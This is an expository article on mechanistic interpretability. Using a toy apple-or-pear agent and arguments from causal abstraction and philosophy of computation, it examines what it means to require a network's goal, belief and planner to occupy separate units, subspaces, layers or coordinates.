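# Requiring a network's goals, beliefs and planner to occupy separate subspaces

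## What it means to find a goal, a belief and a planner in a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that explains a trained neural network by its internal computation. Some researchers in the field describe networks in the terms used for agents. For example, they might say that a network that steers a mouse through a maze has a goal (the cheese), holds beliefs about where the walls are, and uses both to plan a route. But training produces large tables of numbers, so anyone who claims that some of those numbers amount to a goal has to specify how to translate them into one. With enough freedom in choosing the translation, one can find a goal almost anywhere. One proposed restriction is to require that the goal, the belief and the planner sit in separate parts of the network. Stating this requirement precisely takes some vocabulary, most of it from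 a body of theory called causal abstraction.

### Activations and causal models

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit holds one number, its activation, which depends on the numbers in the previous layer. A layer's activations, written in order, form a vector. For example, a layer whose two units hold 0.3 and −1.2 is the point (0.3, −1.2) in a plane. A subspace is a flat slice through the origin of the space of possible activations. In a plane, this is a straight line through (0, 0). A line along an axis involves only one unit, while a slanted line involves both.

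A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each from others. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two variables: a digit X, which starts at 0, and a truth value Y, which is true when X exceeds 5. An intervention fixes a variable at a chosen value and lets the other rules run as before. Fixing X at 7 makes Y true, but fixing Y at "true" leaves X at 0, because X does not depend on Y. A neural network is also a causal model, with a variable for every unit. One can therefore test whether interventions on the network have the same effects as matching interventions on a proposed explanation, which is a much smaller causal model. If they do, the small model is a causal abstraction of the network.

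### The claim under test

The small model has separate variables for the goal and the belief, and a planning step that computes the action from the two. Its notion of a goal is close to the one cognitive scientists use. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) describe goals as representations that combine flexibly with knowledge of the world to produce rational behaviour. They recall a classic test from animal psychology, in which an experimenter moves the water in a maze that a rat has learned. If the rat stops running to the old spot after minimal retraining, that is evidence of a goal, whereas a rat that keeps going there may only have a habit.

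*What Does It Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) offers a criterion for the belief. A network contains a world model if some simple function, such as a linear one, maps its activations to a simplified state of the world. The paper's example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose activations yield its position on a floor plan. Neither this criterion nor the claim under test requires the network to be able to simulate the results of actions. The planner is then whatever turns such a description into a choice. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) calls the world model descriptive and the planner normative, and warns that conflating them hides whether a failure came from wrong dynamics, a wrong objective or a poor search. It groups the objective with the planner, whereas the claim under test treats the objective as a separate component.

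It is often impossible to distinguish a network's goal, beliefs and planner from its behaviour alone. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, as it moves about a grid. An agent that misses its target may still be acting sensibly on a mistaken picture of the grid. To allow for this, the researchers decoded a map of the grid from the model's activations and judged its moves against that map.

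People also want to change what they find. In the essay *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth proposes to locate a trained system's internal search process, locate or write down the target we want in the system's own internal concepts, and point the search at that target. The rest of what the system has learned would stay in place. As a small precedent, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, found 11 channels (groups of units) that track the cheese in a maze, and could steer where the network went by modifying a single activation. It is unclear whether this scales. In the comments under Wentworth's essay, Rohin Shah doubted that the systems we care about will contain a search that anyone can retarget, partly because efficient search relies on shortcuts specific to one goal, so changing the goal requires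 changing the shortcuts too.

### An agent that wants an apple or a pear

A toy agent small enough to check by hand illustrates these ideas. It does not come from any of the works named above.

The agent stands between an apple and a pear. Its goal g is +1 if it wants the apple and −1 if it wants the pear. Its belief w is +1 if it thinks the apple is on the left and −1 if it thinks the apple is on the right. The pear is always on the other side. The agent's plan is the product p = g × w, and it moves left if p = +1 and right if p = −1. An agent that wants the pear (g = −1) and thinks the apple is on the right (w = −1) gets p = +1 and goes left, where it expects the pear.

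Now suppose that a network implements this agent, with g and w in a layer of two units and p in the next layer. There are many ways to store two facts in two units. Three of them will do:

- *Separate units.* The first unit holds g and the second holds w.
- *Rotated units.* The first unit holds (g + w)/√2 and the second holds (g − w)/√2. This is the same pair of numbers seen along axes tilted by 45° (with one axis flipped, which makes no difference here).
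- *A single number.* The first unit holds k = 2g + w, and the second sits idle at 0.

| The agent wants | and believes the apple is | (g, w) | Separate units | Rotated units | Single number | p, next layer | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple | left | (+1, +1) | (1, 1) | (√2, 0) | (3, 0) | +1 | left |
| apple | right | (+1, −1) | (1, −1) | (0, √2) | (1, 0) | −1 | right |
| pear | left | (−1, +1) | (−1, 1) | (0, −√2) | (−1, 0) | −1 | right |
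| pear | right | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (−√2, 0) | (−3, 0) | +1 | left |

Each coding keeps the four states distinct and lets the next layer compute the plan p. If the two activations are h₁ and h₂, and the next layer can take absolute values, then p = |h₁ + h₂| − 1 with separate units and p = (|h₁| − |h₂|)/√2 with rotated units. With the single number, p = |k| − 2. Networks built with these three codings behave identically in every situation, so an observer couldn't tell from the agent's walk which one it was using.

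They differ internally. With separate units, an observer can read the goal from the first unit. With rotated units, no single unit always reveals the goal. When the first unit is 0, for example, the agent may want either fruit. With the single number k, the sign gives the goal, the absolute value gives the plan, and subtracting 2g from k leaves the belief.

### Swapping activations

The standard test of such a reading is the interchange intervention. Researchers run the network on a base input, replace part of its activation with the value that part takes on a second input, called the source, and let the run continue. They then make the corresponding swap in the causal model and compare the two outputs.

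Suppose the base is an agent that wants the apple and believes it is on the left, and the source is an agent that wants the pear and has the same belief. The causal model combines the source's goal with the base's belief and predicts a move to the right. With separate units, swapping the first unit changes (1, 1) to (−1, 1), and the agent goes right, as predicted. With rotated units, the same swap changes (√2, 0) to (0, 0), a state that never occurs when the network runs normally, so p = 0 and the agent doesn't move.

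Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the output that the causal model predicts. The toy agent has four states and so sixteen pairs of base and source. If we assume that the first unit holds the goal, separate units score 16 out of 16. Rotated units score 4, counting a standstill as a miss, because they succeed only when base and source are the same state and the swap changes nothing. The single number scores 8, because swapping k brings over the source's belief along with its goal, which gives the predicted output only when the two beliefs agree. Real networks have too many pairs to try them all, and *PLOT* (2026), like most of this literature, reports IIA over the pairs it evaluates. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a high IIA does not suffice for a faithful reading.

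### Changing the coordinates first

The rotated units' low score seems unfair, since the two units together still encode the goal. An alignment map fixes this by re-coding the activations invertibly into new coordinates, in which one then looks for the variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) define the procedure: one applies the map, swaps a coordinate, applies the inverse, and runs the rest of the network. For the rotated units, the new coordinates are (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and (h₁ − h₂)/√2, which recover g and w. Swapping the first new coordinate now scores 16 out of 16.

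Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced the idea in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), using a network much like the following one. The network computes "A and B" by rotating its two inputs (1 for true, 0 for false) by 20°, adding the two resulting activations and subtracting 1.8. A positive total means "true". If the base input is "false, true" and the source input is "true, true", replacing the base's first value with the source's should give "true". But replacing the first unit's activation gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means "false". Undoing the rotation, swapping the first value and rotating back gives 0.08, which correctly means "true".

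Nobody knows the angle in a trained network beforehand, so their method, distributed alignment search, finds it by gradient descent while the network's weights stay frozen. They tried it on a network trained to judge whether the objects in two pairs are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. The causal model had one variable per pair, recording whether its objects were equal. The best assignment of the two variables to groups of units reached an IIA of 0.73, and the best rotation reached 1.00. Researchers now use the same search on large language models, as in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how Llama handles sums over cyclic concepts.

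Linear re-coding doesn't fully work for the single number k, because its four states lie on one line and a linear map can only carry them to another line. The best score that any linear re-coding can reach for the goal is 12 out of 16. A non-linear map succeeds. It first adds +1 to the idle unit when k is 3 or −1, and −1 when k is 1 or −3, so that the idle unit holds w. It then subtracts w from k and halves the result, so that the first coordinate holds g. Every step is reversible, so this is a legitimate alignment map, and under it the goal swap scores 16 out of 16. However, the map itself does a good deal of computing. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that any network can be matched to any algorithm if there is no limit on such maps.

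### The demand for separate parts

The disjointness requirement says that the goal, the belief and the planner must occupy separate parts of the network. In causal abstraction, the general form of this idea is constructive abstraction. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, describe it as sorting the low-level variables into non-overlapping blocks, with perhaps one block left over, and computing each high-level variable from its own block. The causal abstraction literature states this condition for variables of any kind. Applying it to goals, beliefs and planners is an inference from the general theory that those papers do not draw.

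The requirement is meant to stop an observer from reading a goal into a network that has none. Suppose a device registers where the apple is but always moves left. An observer could claim that its goal is to get whichever fruit is on the left. The observer sets g equal to w, and since w × w is always +1, the model of goal, belief and plan fits everything the device does. This interpretation treats one unit as both the belief and the goal, which the requirement forbids. The requirement should also help people who want to edit the goal. If the goal has its own subspace, they can overwrite it without changing the belief, whereas overwriting k replaces both.

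How strict the rule is depends on what counts as a place. Zaghw and colleagues give an example in which two binary variables occupy separate units. If the first unit instead stores the exclusive-or of the two variables (true when exactly one of them is true) and the second stays the same, no information is lost, but the first variable now depends on both units, so the two are no longer separate. In the toy agent's ±1 notation, exclusive-or is multiplication, so the equivalent change would be to store (g × w, w) instead of (g, w). The rotated units raise a milder form of the same difficulty, because their goal and belief share both units but lie along perpendicular directions. In all three codings the goal and the belief share a layer, so a rule that required a separate layer for each component would exclude all three.

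## What "separate" can mean: units, directions, layers and effects

Most versions of the disjointness requirement share one template. An observer re-codes each layer's activations into new coordinates, then sorts those coordinates into non-overlapping groups, one for each component. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) states this template for causal models of any kind and leaves open which re-codings the observer may use. If the observer may use none, the components must occupy separate units. If the observer may rotate the axes, the components must occupy perpendicular subspaces. If the observer may use any invertible linear re-coding, the subspaces need only have no direction in common. If the observer may use any invertible re-coding, including nonlinear ones, the condition is so loose that all three codings of the fruit-seeking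 agent meet it. A rule about layers does not fit this template. The pape­r's theory is general, so applying it to goals, beliefs and planners is an inference.

### Disjoint units

The strictest version of separateness allows no re-coding. Beckers and Halpern (2018) formally defined it, as constructive abstraction, in *Abstracting Causal Models*. They open by asking whether a model made of beliefs, desires and intentions can faithfully abstract a model made of neurons, but their worked examples concern such things as voters, pixels and an object in a gravitational field.

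For a small causal model with variables Y₁, …, Yₙ, the network's units are divided into n + 1 non-overlapping cells, Z₁, …, Zₙ₊₁. A rule τᵢ computes each Yᵢ from the units in Zᵢ alone. The last cell holds the leftover units and is the only one that may be empty. Every intervention on the small model must also have a counterpart in the network with a matching effect.

A cell can hold several units. Geiger, Harding and Icard build a thirteen-unit network for the equality task described earlier, which compares two pairs of objects. Two units in the first hidden layer form the cell for "the first pair is equal", and the rule τ checks whether they hold the same value. All four units in the second hidden layer go into the leftover cell.

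An example from Beckers and Halpern shows why the cells must not overlap. The small model counts the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half of a 100 × 100 grid of black and white pixels. The two halves share a quarter of the grid, so blackening the whole upper half gives the left half at least 2,500 black pixels. The two counts therefore cannot be set independently.

The agent with separate units passes, with the first unit as the goal's cell, the second as the belief's, and the unit in the next layer as the plan's. The agent with rotated units fails because no single unit always reveals the goal. The goal's cell therefore needs both units, which leaves none in that layer for the belief. The agent with a single number also fails, because one unit holds both the goal and the belief, while the other is idle and belongs in the leftover cell.

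*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes abstraction based on a partition of units as perhaps the paradigmatic notion of causal abstraction, and as particularly useful for AI models. But as Geiger and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction*, interpretability researchers mostly expect a concept to be spread over many units that also serve other concepts, and a partition of units cannot capture that.

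### Disjoint subspaces

The natural fix is to sort directions instead of units. Two subspaces are separate in a weak sense if they share only the zero vector, and in a strong sense if every vector in one is perpendicular to every vector in the other. The strong sense, called orthogonality, implies the weak one, but not vice versa.

None of the three codings distinguishes the two senses, so a fourth is useful. In this coding, called *oblique* here, the first unit holds g + w and the second holds w. The four states, in the order of the earlier table, are (2, 1), (0, −1), (0, 1) and (−2, −1), and the next layer can compute the plan as p = |h₁| − 1. Changing the goal moves the state along the line through (1, 0), while changing the belief moves it along the line through (1, 1). The lines cross only at zero, at an angle of 45°.

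In the weak sense, each component's subspace must meet the span of the other two only at zero. If the subspaces of the goal, the belief and the planner have dimensions a, b and c, and the layer has d units, then a + b + c can be at most d. Checking the subspaces in pairs is not enough, since three different lines through the origin of a plane meet pairwise only at zero, but each lies in the span of the other two. The toy agent's first layer therefore has no room for a third line, and the plan has to be in the next layer. The weak condition is easy to meet in a layer with thousands of units, because two randomly chosen subspaces of a hundred dimensions each will almost certainly share only the zero vector.

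Principal angles measure how far two subspaces are from sharing a direction. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among vectors perpendicular to those already chosen, and there are as many angles as the smaller subspace has dimensions. The subspaces share a direction if any angle is 0° and are orthogonal if every angle is 90°.

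Take a layer of four units, and suppose the goal's subspace consists of the first two. Let the vectors (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) span the belief's subspace. Both pairs of vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular within their pair, so the dot products between the pairs contain all the information needed:

| | (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.8 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

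The cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of this matrix, 0.8 and 0, so the angles are about 37° and 90°. The subspaces share no direction, but they are not orthogonal, so anyone who overwrites the first two units to change the goal will also overwrite part of the belief.

The agent's separate-unit and rotated-unit codings keep the goal and belief separate in both senses. The oblique coding does so only in the weak sense. The single-number coding does so in neither, because changing either the goal or the belief moves k = 2g + w along the same line.

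A network can keep two things apart without storing them at right angles, so the weak sense of "separate" can be enough. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish the direction along which a layer stores a feature from the direction used to read it by a dot product. To avoid interference, a feature's storage direction has to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' reading directions, but the angle between two storage directions can be small. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) uses the stricter, orthogonal sense, dividing a language model's representation space into a subspace for a concept and its orthogonal complement.

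In the oblique coding, the goal equals h₁ − h₂, so its reading direction is (1, −1), which is perpendicular to the belief's storage direction, (1, 1). Anyone who knows both directions can replace the goal without changing the belief, and goal swaps then score 16 out of 16. Someone who assumes right angles will instead swap everything along (1, 0), the whole first unit, which also copies the source's belief and lowers the score to 8.

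### Orthogonality depends on the inner product

Whether two vectors are perpendicular depends on the inner product, a rule that assigns a number to each pair of vectors and counts them as perpendicular when that number is 0. The ordinary dot product is one of many such rules. In the rotated coding, the goal lies along (1, 1) and the belief along (1, −1), whose dot product is 1 − 1 = 0. Doubling every activation of the second unit and halving the weights from it to the next layer leaves the network's computation unchanged, but the two directions become (1, 2) and (1, −2). Their dot product is −3, and the lines cross at about 53°. Conversely, switching to the coordinates h₁ − h₂ and h₂ makes the oblique coding perpendicular.

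Real language models have the same freedom at their output. They score each possible next word by the dot product of a context vector and a word vector. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a change of coordinates that multiplies the word vectors by an invertible matrix and the context vectors by the inverse of its transpose. The two changes cancel in the dot product, so the probabilities stay the same, but the angles between concepts can change.

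*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) sorts the common measurements by which changes of coordinates preserve them. Every invertible linear change preserves the dimension of the intersection of two subspaces. Only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling preserve orthogonality and principal angles. The weak sense of separation is therefore more robust to changes of coordinates than the strong sense, though it is also easier to satisfy.

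The attention step of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, compares "query" vectors with "key" vectors by dot products, so a matching change to the keys can cancel any invertible linear change to the queries. Yao and colleagues show that angles among queries or among keys can therefore change without changing the function the model computes. These changes don't affect the model's main running vector, so they give no reason to distrust angles there. Yao and colleagues accept the objection that a trained network has one particular set of weights, whose geometry is a fact about that network, but they ask anyone who wants to generalise from it to show that the geometry recurs across training runs.

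One could choose the inner product to suit the purpose. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses a "causal" inner product, which corrects for the way the model's word vectors vary together and so tends to make independently variable concepts perpendicular. Using it to test the disjointness requirement risks circularity. If the observer picks the inner product because it makes separable concepts perpendicular, then perpendicularity is weak evidence that the goal and the belief are separate. Yao and colleagues cite a related worry, that directions in high-dimensional spaces tend to be nearly perpendicular anyway and that the correction itself can make them so. The ordinary dot product still has some support, since *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that training by gradient descent can favour nearly perpendicular directions for independent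 concepts, even though the training objective does not single that product out.

### More features than dimensions

According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer often does not have room for everything it stores, contrary to what the dimension budget assumes. A network may represent far more features (properties of the input, such as being a question or being about dogs) than a layer has dimensions, by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that this causes interference, where activating one feature slightly activates the others whose directions overlap with it.

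A network can represent more features than it has units if few features are active at a time. Garg and colleagues prove that when at most k of m features are active, a number of units proportional to k² log m is enough to read every feature by a dot product with error at most ε, and that roughly this many are necessary. For a fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of units. In their construction, any two directions overlap by less than ε/k, so the interference from k active features adds up to at most ε.

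A strict rule cannot survive this kind of crowding. Put three directions in a plane at 120° to one another, two for beliefs and one for a goal:

- first belief: (1, 0)
- second belief: (−½, √3/2)
- goal: (−½, −√3/2)

The vectors for the two beliefs and the goal add up to zero, so a layer with both beliefs fully active is in the same state as a layer with neither active and the goal at −1. The two belief vectors span the plane, which includes the goal's line. Likewise, if the directions of a rich world model span all of a wide layer, no direction is left for the goal, however small its subspace is.

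That leaves a graded version of the rule, which limits overlap instead of forbidding it, and someone has to choose the limit. Overlap may affect goals less than other features. Superposition causes the least interference between features that rarely occur together, but an agent's goal and the beliefs it acts on must be active at the same time. Training to reduce errors might therefore lead the network to represent them with less overlap, though this is a conjecture that the papers on superposition do not establish.

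Researchers disagree about how well established superposition is. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) calls it the norm in widely deployed architectures, and notes that the language model Llama 3 8B maps 4,096 dimensions to a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis. Because Llama has more tokens than dimensions, its output directions cannot all be perpendicular, but this does not show whether a model's goals, if it has any, overlap with its beliefs.

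### Disjoint layers

A rule that gives each component its own layer fits badly with how networks pass information along. In a plain network, each layer receives only the previous layer's output. If the goal is in layer 3 and the belief in layer 5, a planner in layer 6 can use both only if layer 5 also carries the goal. This is why the toy agent fails under every coding.

A transformer carries information from layer to layer in a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer adds to this vector, so if r is the vector before a layer, the vector after it is r + f(r). A goal written in layer 3 is therefore also present in layers 4, 5 and 6 unless a later layer cancels it.

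Requiring different layers to *write* the components would not rule out the single number k. An early layer could write 2g into the first unit and a later one could add w to it. The goal and the belief would then be stored entirely in the same unit, even though different layers wrote them.

Recurrent networks apply the same layer at every time step, so the rule, taken literally, rejects any that keep their goals, beliefs and plans in that layer. The usual remedy is to unroll the network, treating each time step as a new layer. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention this way of turning a system with loops into one without. But after unrolling, the same physical units count as two separate places if they hold a goal at one time step and a belief at the next. A network can then satisfy the rule by separating goals and beliefs only in time, which is little help to an engineer who wants to know which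 units to edit.

### Disjoint coordinates after any re-coding

The loosest version keeps the partition but allows any invertible re-coding. Sutter and colleagues state it formally in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. The alignment map may be any one-to-one function from a layer's activations onto equally many new coordinates, but it applies to one layer at a time, so it cannot combine activations from different layers.

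All the codings pass, though the single number needs the non-linear map that moves w into the idle unit. Here "separate" describes a set of operations rather than a place in the network. Geiger and colleagues give the example of setting one digit of a whole number. Changing the tens digit of 347 to 9 gives 397 and leaves the other digits alone, although all three digits belong to one number. Such operations behave like interventions on separate variables because operations on different digits give the same result in either order, and a second operation on the same digit overrides the first.

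Operations of this kind can be defined on the number k. The operation that sets the goal to "pear" subtracts 4 if k is positive and otherwise does nothing. The operation that sets the belief to "left" adds 2 if k is 1 or −3 and otherwise does nothing. Starting from k = 1, the goal operation gives −3 and the belief operation then gives −1. In the opposite order, they give 3 and then −1. By this standard, the goal and the belief are perfectly separate inside a single unit.

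### Disjointness, locality and causal isolation

People who argue for separate parts often treat three different properties as one. *Disjointness* means that no two components share a place. *Locality* means that each component sits in a small, identifiable part of the network. *Causal isolation* means that changing one component doesn't change the values of the others, except where the causal model predicts it will. Each property can occur without the other two. In the following cases, the places are units.

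A network can satisfy disjointness alone. For example, a recurrent layer of 1,000 units could store the goal across the odd-numbered units and the belief across the even-numbered ones. At the next time step, the connections overwrite the belief with a value computed from the goal, so the agent comes to believe whatever suits its goal. The two components share no units, but each takes up half the layer, and editing the goal changes the belief even though the agent's causal model has no link from goal to belief.

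Locality alone does not separate the goal from the belief. The single number k is stored in one unit, which is as local as a code can be, but the goal and the belief share that unit, so overwriting it replaces both.

Causal isolation can occur without the other two kinds of separation. Suppose the two values in the rotated coding are repeated 500 times across 1,000 units. Every unit helps store both the goal and the belief, so the code is neither disjoint nor local. Yet an editor can change the goal and leave the belief exactly as it was by adjusting all the units in the right proportions. If directions count as places instead of units, the same code passes all three tests, so anyone claiming separation has to specify which version they mean.

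Disjoint places can also hold the same content. Suppose a layer of three units holds (g, w, g), and the next layer takes the goal to be the average of the first and third. These two units lie along orthogonal lines, and both carry the goal. If an editor finds the goal in the first unit and flips it from +1 to −1, the third unit still holds +1, so the average is 0 and the agent stands still.

Causal isolation therefore needs its own measurement. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides one in a benchmark about facts that language models recall. For example, the method replaces part of the model's activation for "Paris" with the corresponding part for "Tokyo". If that part encodes only the continent, the model should place Paris in Asia but still answer that people there speak French. The *Cause* score is the share of replacements that change the targeted attribute to the source's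 value (here, Asia). The *Iso* score is the share that leave the other attributes unchanged, and the overall score is the average of the two.

If we apply this scheme to the toy agent and read the goal and belief off the layer after each swap, separate units score 1 for both Cause and Iso. Swapping k scores 1 for Cause but only 0.5 for Iso, because it transfers the source's belief along with its goal. The average of 0.75 obscures the low Iso score. Huang and colleagues warn that two attributes may not be fully separable in a given model, in which case no method could score 1 on both.

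*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that directions orthogonal within one layer can still affect one another as the computation proceeds through later layers.

The table compares the codings, including the oblique one, with the versions of the disjointness requirement. "Orthogonal" refers to the ordinary dot product.

| Coding | Disjoint units | Orthogonal subspaces | Subspaces that meet only at zero | Disjoint layers | Disjoint coordinates after any re-coding |
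|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate units | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Rotated units | fails | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Oblique | fails | fails | passes | fails | passes |
| Single number | fails | fails | fails | fails | passes |

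## Why some separation condition is needed at all

The single number k fails every version of the requirement except the loosest, yet the agent that uses it behaves exactly like the others. The reason for rejecting it comes from philosophers of computation, who asked what a physical system must be like to implement, or carry out, a given computation. If the definition of implementation is too loose, every object implements every computation. Their arguments concern computations in general, so applying them to a network's goals, beliefs and planner is an inference.

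### Putnam's rock

In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine with a finite list of states and a rule for moving between them. Take an automaton that alternates between states A and B, and a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Outside radiation and gravity keep changing the rock, so its exact physical state never repeats. Call its states in those seven minutes s₁ to s₇. Let "A" mean "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and let "B" mean "s₂, s₄ or s₆". Under these labels, the rock goes through ABABABA, just as the automaton does. Different labels would make the rock follow any other automaton.

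The trick depends on disjunctions, labels that apply to any one of several physical states. Banning them would also rule out ordinary computers, whose states are disjunctions of electrical signals in different places, as Sprevak (2012) points out in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, objects that the rock follows the sequence only by luck. In a real implementation, a system in a state labelled A would move to a state labelled B however it had reached A, even if its surroundings had been slightly different. The same must hold for transitions that the actual run never uses. But he then shows that, even with these requirements, any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no input. The clock runs through a fixed series of states whatever happens around it, which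 makes the transitions reliable. The dial stays wherever someone sets it, and its unused positions provide physical states for the parts of the automaton that the run does not reach.

Automata with inputs are harder to imitate, because a clock ignores its inputs. A recorder that stores every input solves this by putting the object into a different state after each possible history. An observer can then label each state with whatever state the automaton would have reached. Any object with a dial and a recorder therefore implements every automaton that gives the same outputs as the object. Chalmers imagines a device that always outputs 0, and a second machine that works out whether a number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If we add a dial and a recorder to the first device, it counts as testing for primes.

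The same definition would too easily count the fruit-seeking agent as planning. A device that turned left and right at the correct times and recorded what it had seen would count as combining a goal with a belief, regardless of how it chose its moves.

### States with several components

Chalmers attributes this result to using automata whose states have no internal structure. He replaces them with combinatorial-state automata, whose states are lists of components. Each component has its own rule for computing its next value from the previous list and the inputs. For the fruit-seeking agent, the list is [g, w, p], and the rule for p multiplies the previous values of g and w.

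A system implements such an automaton only if its physical state divides into a matching list of components and every transition holds for every combination of their values, including combinations that never occur. Chalmers also requires each component to correspond to a distinct physical region. Geiger and colleagues treat the components as the variables of a causal model, so this requirement closely resembles the partition of units in constructive abstraction.

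A separation condition rules out the rock with a clock and a dial. It requires that changing the part labelled "goal", while leaving the part labelled "belief" alone, produces the plan that the rule predicts for the new goal and the unchanged belief. Few systems have parts that interact in this way by accident.

### The collapse argument

Chalmers argues that the components of a combinatorial-state automaton must correspond to distinct regions of the system that implements it. If the components could be any disjunctions of the system's whole states, the automaton would be no harder to implement than one whose states have no components.

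The layer that holds k implements a plain automaton with four states and no components. The agent goes left when k is 3 or −3 and right when k is 1 or −1. So far, this description makes no reference to goals or beliefs.

Now define the components as disjunctions:

- The agent *wants the apple* if k is 3 or 1.
- The agent *wants the pear* if k is −1 or −3.
- The agent *believes the apple is on the left* if k is 3 or −1.
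- The agent *believes the apple is on the right* if k is 1 or −3.

The four values of k correspond one-to-one with the four pairs of goal and belief. Under these definitions, the rule that an agent goes left if it wants the apple and believes the apple is on the left means that the agent goes left if k is 3, which the plain automaton already guarantees. The other three rules reduce to facts about single values of k in the same way. Anything that implements the four-state automaton therefore implements the one with a goal and a belief, so saying that the agent has two components adds nothing to saying that it has four states.

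The argument would also work with groupings that look less natural than those the formula k = 2g + w produces. If the four values were 7, 0, 12 and 5, "7 or 0" could still count as wanting the apple and "7 or 12" as believing it is on the left. Sprevak packs a list of any length into one number by using its components as exponents of successive primes. If "apple" and "left" count as 1 while "pear" and "right" count as 2, the four states become 6, 18, 12 and 36. On paper, the list and the number describe the same machine, so only something about the physical system can make one of them the better description.

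Chalmers supplies the missing condition by stipulating that the physical differences that matter to each component must lie in a separate region. The single number therefore fails, as it does under constructive abstraction, while separate units pass. Chalmers worried that the condition might be too strong, since a computer with virtual memory moves its data from place to place.

Even if the goal and the belief occupy separate units, the rule p = g × w cannot determine which is which. There are 24 ways to match the four states to the four pairs of goal and belief, and four of them satisfy the rule. One of these four swaps the goal and the belief throughout, which the rule allows because g × w equals w × g. Other evidence is needed to identify the belief, such as which component changes when the agent sees someone move the apple.

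### A false implementation that keeps its regions distinct

Chalmers also found a counterexample to his own condition. It is easiest to follow in a machine that only keeps records and has three registers, one each for the goal, the belief and the plan.

Suppose first that each register records only its own past. If the registers hold the strings a, b and c and the input is I, they next hold aI, bI and cI. An observer can't consistently label these strings with the automaton's goals, beliefs and plans. The plan register goes from c to cI whether the goal register held "apple" or "pear", but the automaton requires a different plan in each case, so cI would need two labels.

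Suppose that every register copies everything. If the registers hold a, b and c and the input is I, all three change to abcI. Each string then contains the whole previous state and the input, so the observer can look up what the automaton would have done and label the string to match. In the plan register, abcI gets the label "left" if a meant "apple" and b meant "left". In the goal register, the same string gets the label given by the rule for goals. This works even if someone combines a goal string from one history with a belief string from another, because the new combination leads to a new string with its own label. The registers occupy distinct regions and every transition is correct, but all the computing happens in the observer's list of labels.

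Chalmers argues in defence that such a machine would soon be impossibly large. With three components, each register triples in length at every step. After 100 steps it is 3¹⁰⁰ (about 5 × 10⁴⁷) times longer, and the machine would be larger than the known universe. More generally, if n components start with k possible values each (this k is unrelated to the agent's single number), each must be able to take kⁿ values after one step and k to the power n² after two. For three components with two values each, the sequence runs 2, 8, 512 and then about 134 million. Chalmers assumes that the size a system needs to encode kᵐ values is proportional to m, so the machine must grow by a factor of n at every step.

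Chalmers concluded that the condition works for physically possible systems. He was still troubled that the copying machine is logically possible, because it seems to lack the right causal structure at any size, and he suggested two repairs. The first requires a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition. The copying machine lacks this, because each transition of the automaton corresponds to a long list of unrelated cases. The second requires the labelled states to be causally relevant to what the system does. This is hard to state correctly, because the prime-testing machine that always outputs 0 does a genuine calculation that makes no difference to its output. Chalmers left the details of both repairs for later work.

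Schiller's *The Swapping Constraint* proposes one restriction on the observer's labels, which is that two physical states may count as the same computational state only if swapping them would leave the system's organisation unchanged. His target is the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's example of a bucket of water that serves as a vending machine. Each coin dropped in makes a unique pattern of ripples, and an output device sorts the ripples into "nothing", "a Coke" and "a Coke with 5c change". If two states of the water that both count as "5c paid" were swapped, the later ripples would be different and someone would have to re-sort them, whereas a real vending machine would need no such adjustment.

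Schiller does not draw the analogy to networks, but researchers could run a similar test on them with an interchange intervention. They would take two inputs on which the agent supposedly wants the apple and swap the goal activations between them. If the swap changes the agent's move, the two activations were not the same goal.

### Critics of the region condition

Sprevak regards the requirement that components be independent as the most important part of Chalmers's account, because it does the most to prevent triviality. But he argues that independence should not be defined in terms of distinct regions. Distinct regions are unnecessary because a system can keep components apart in other ways. Radio stations broadcast through the same space on different frequencies, and some early computers stored data as pulses that travelled through the same tube of mercury at different delays.

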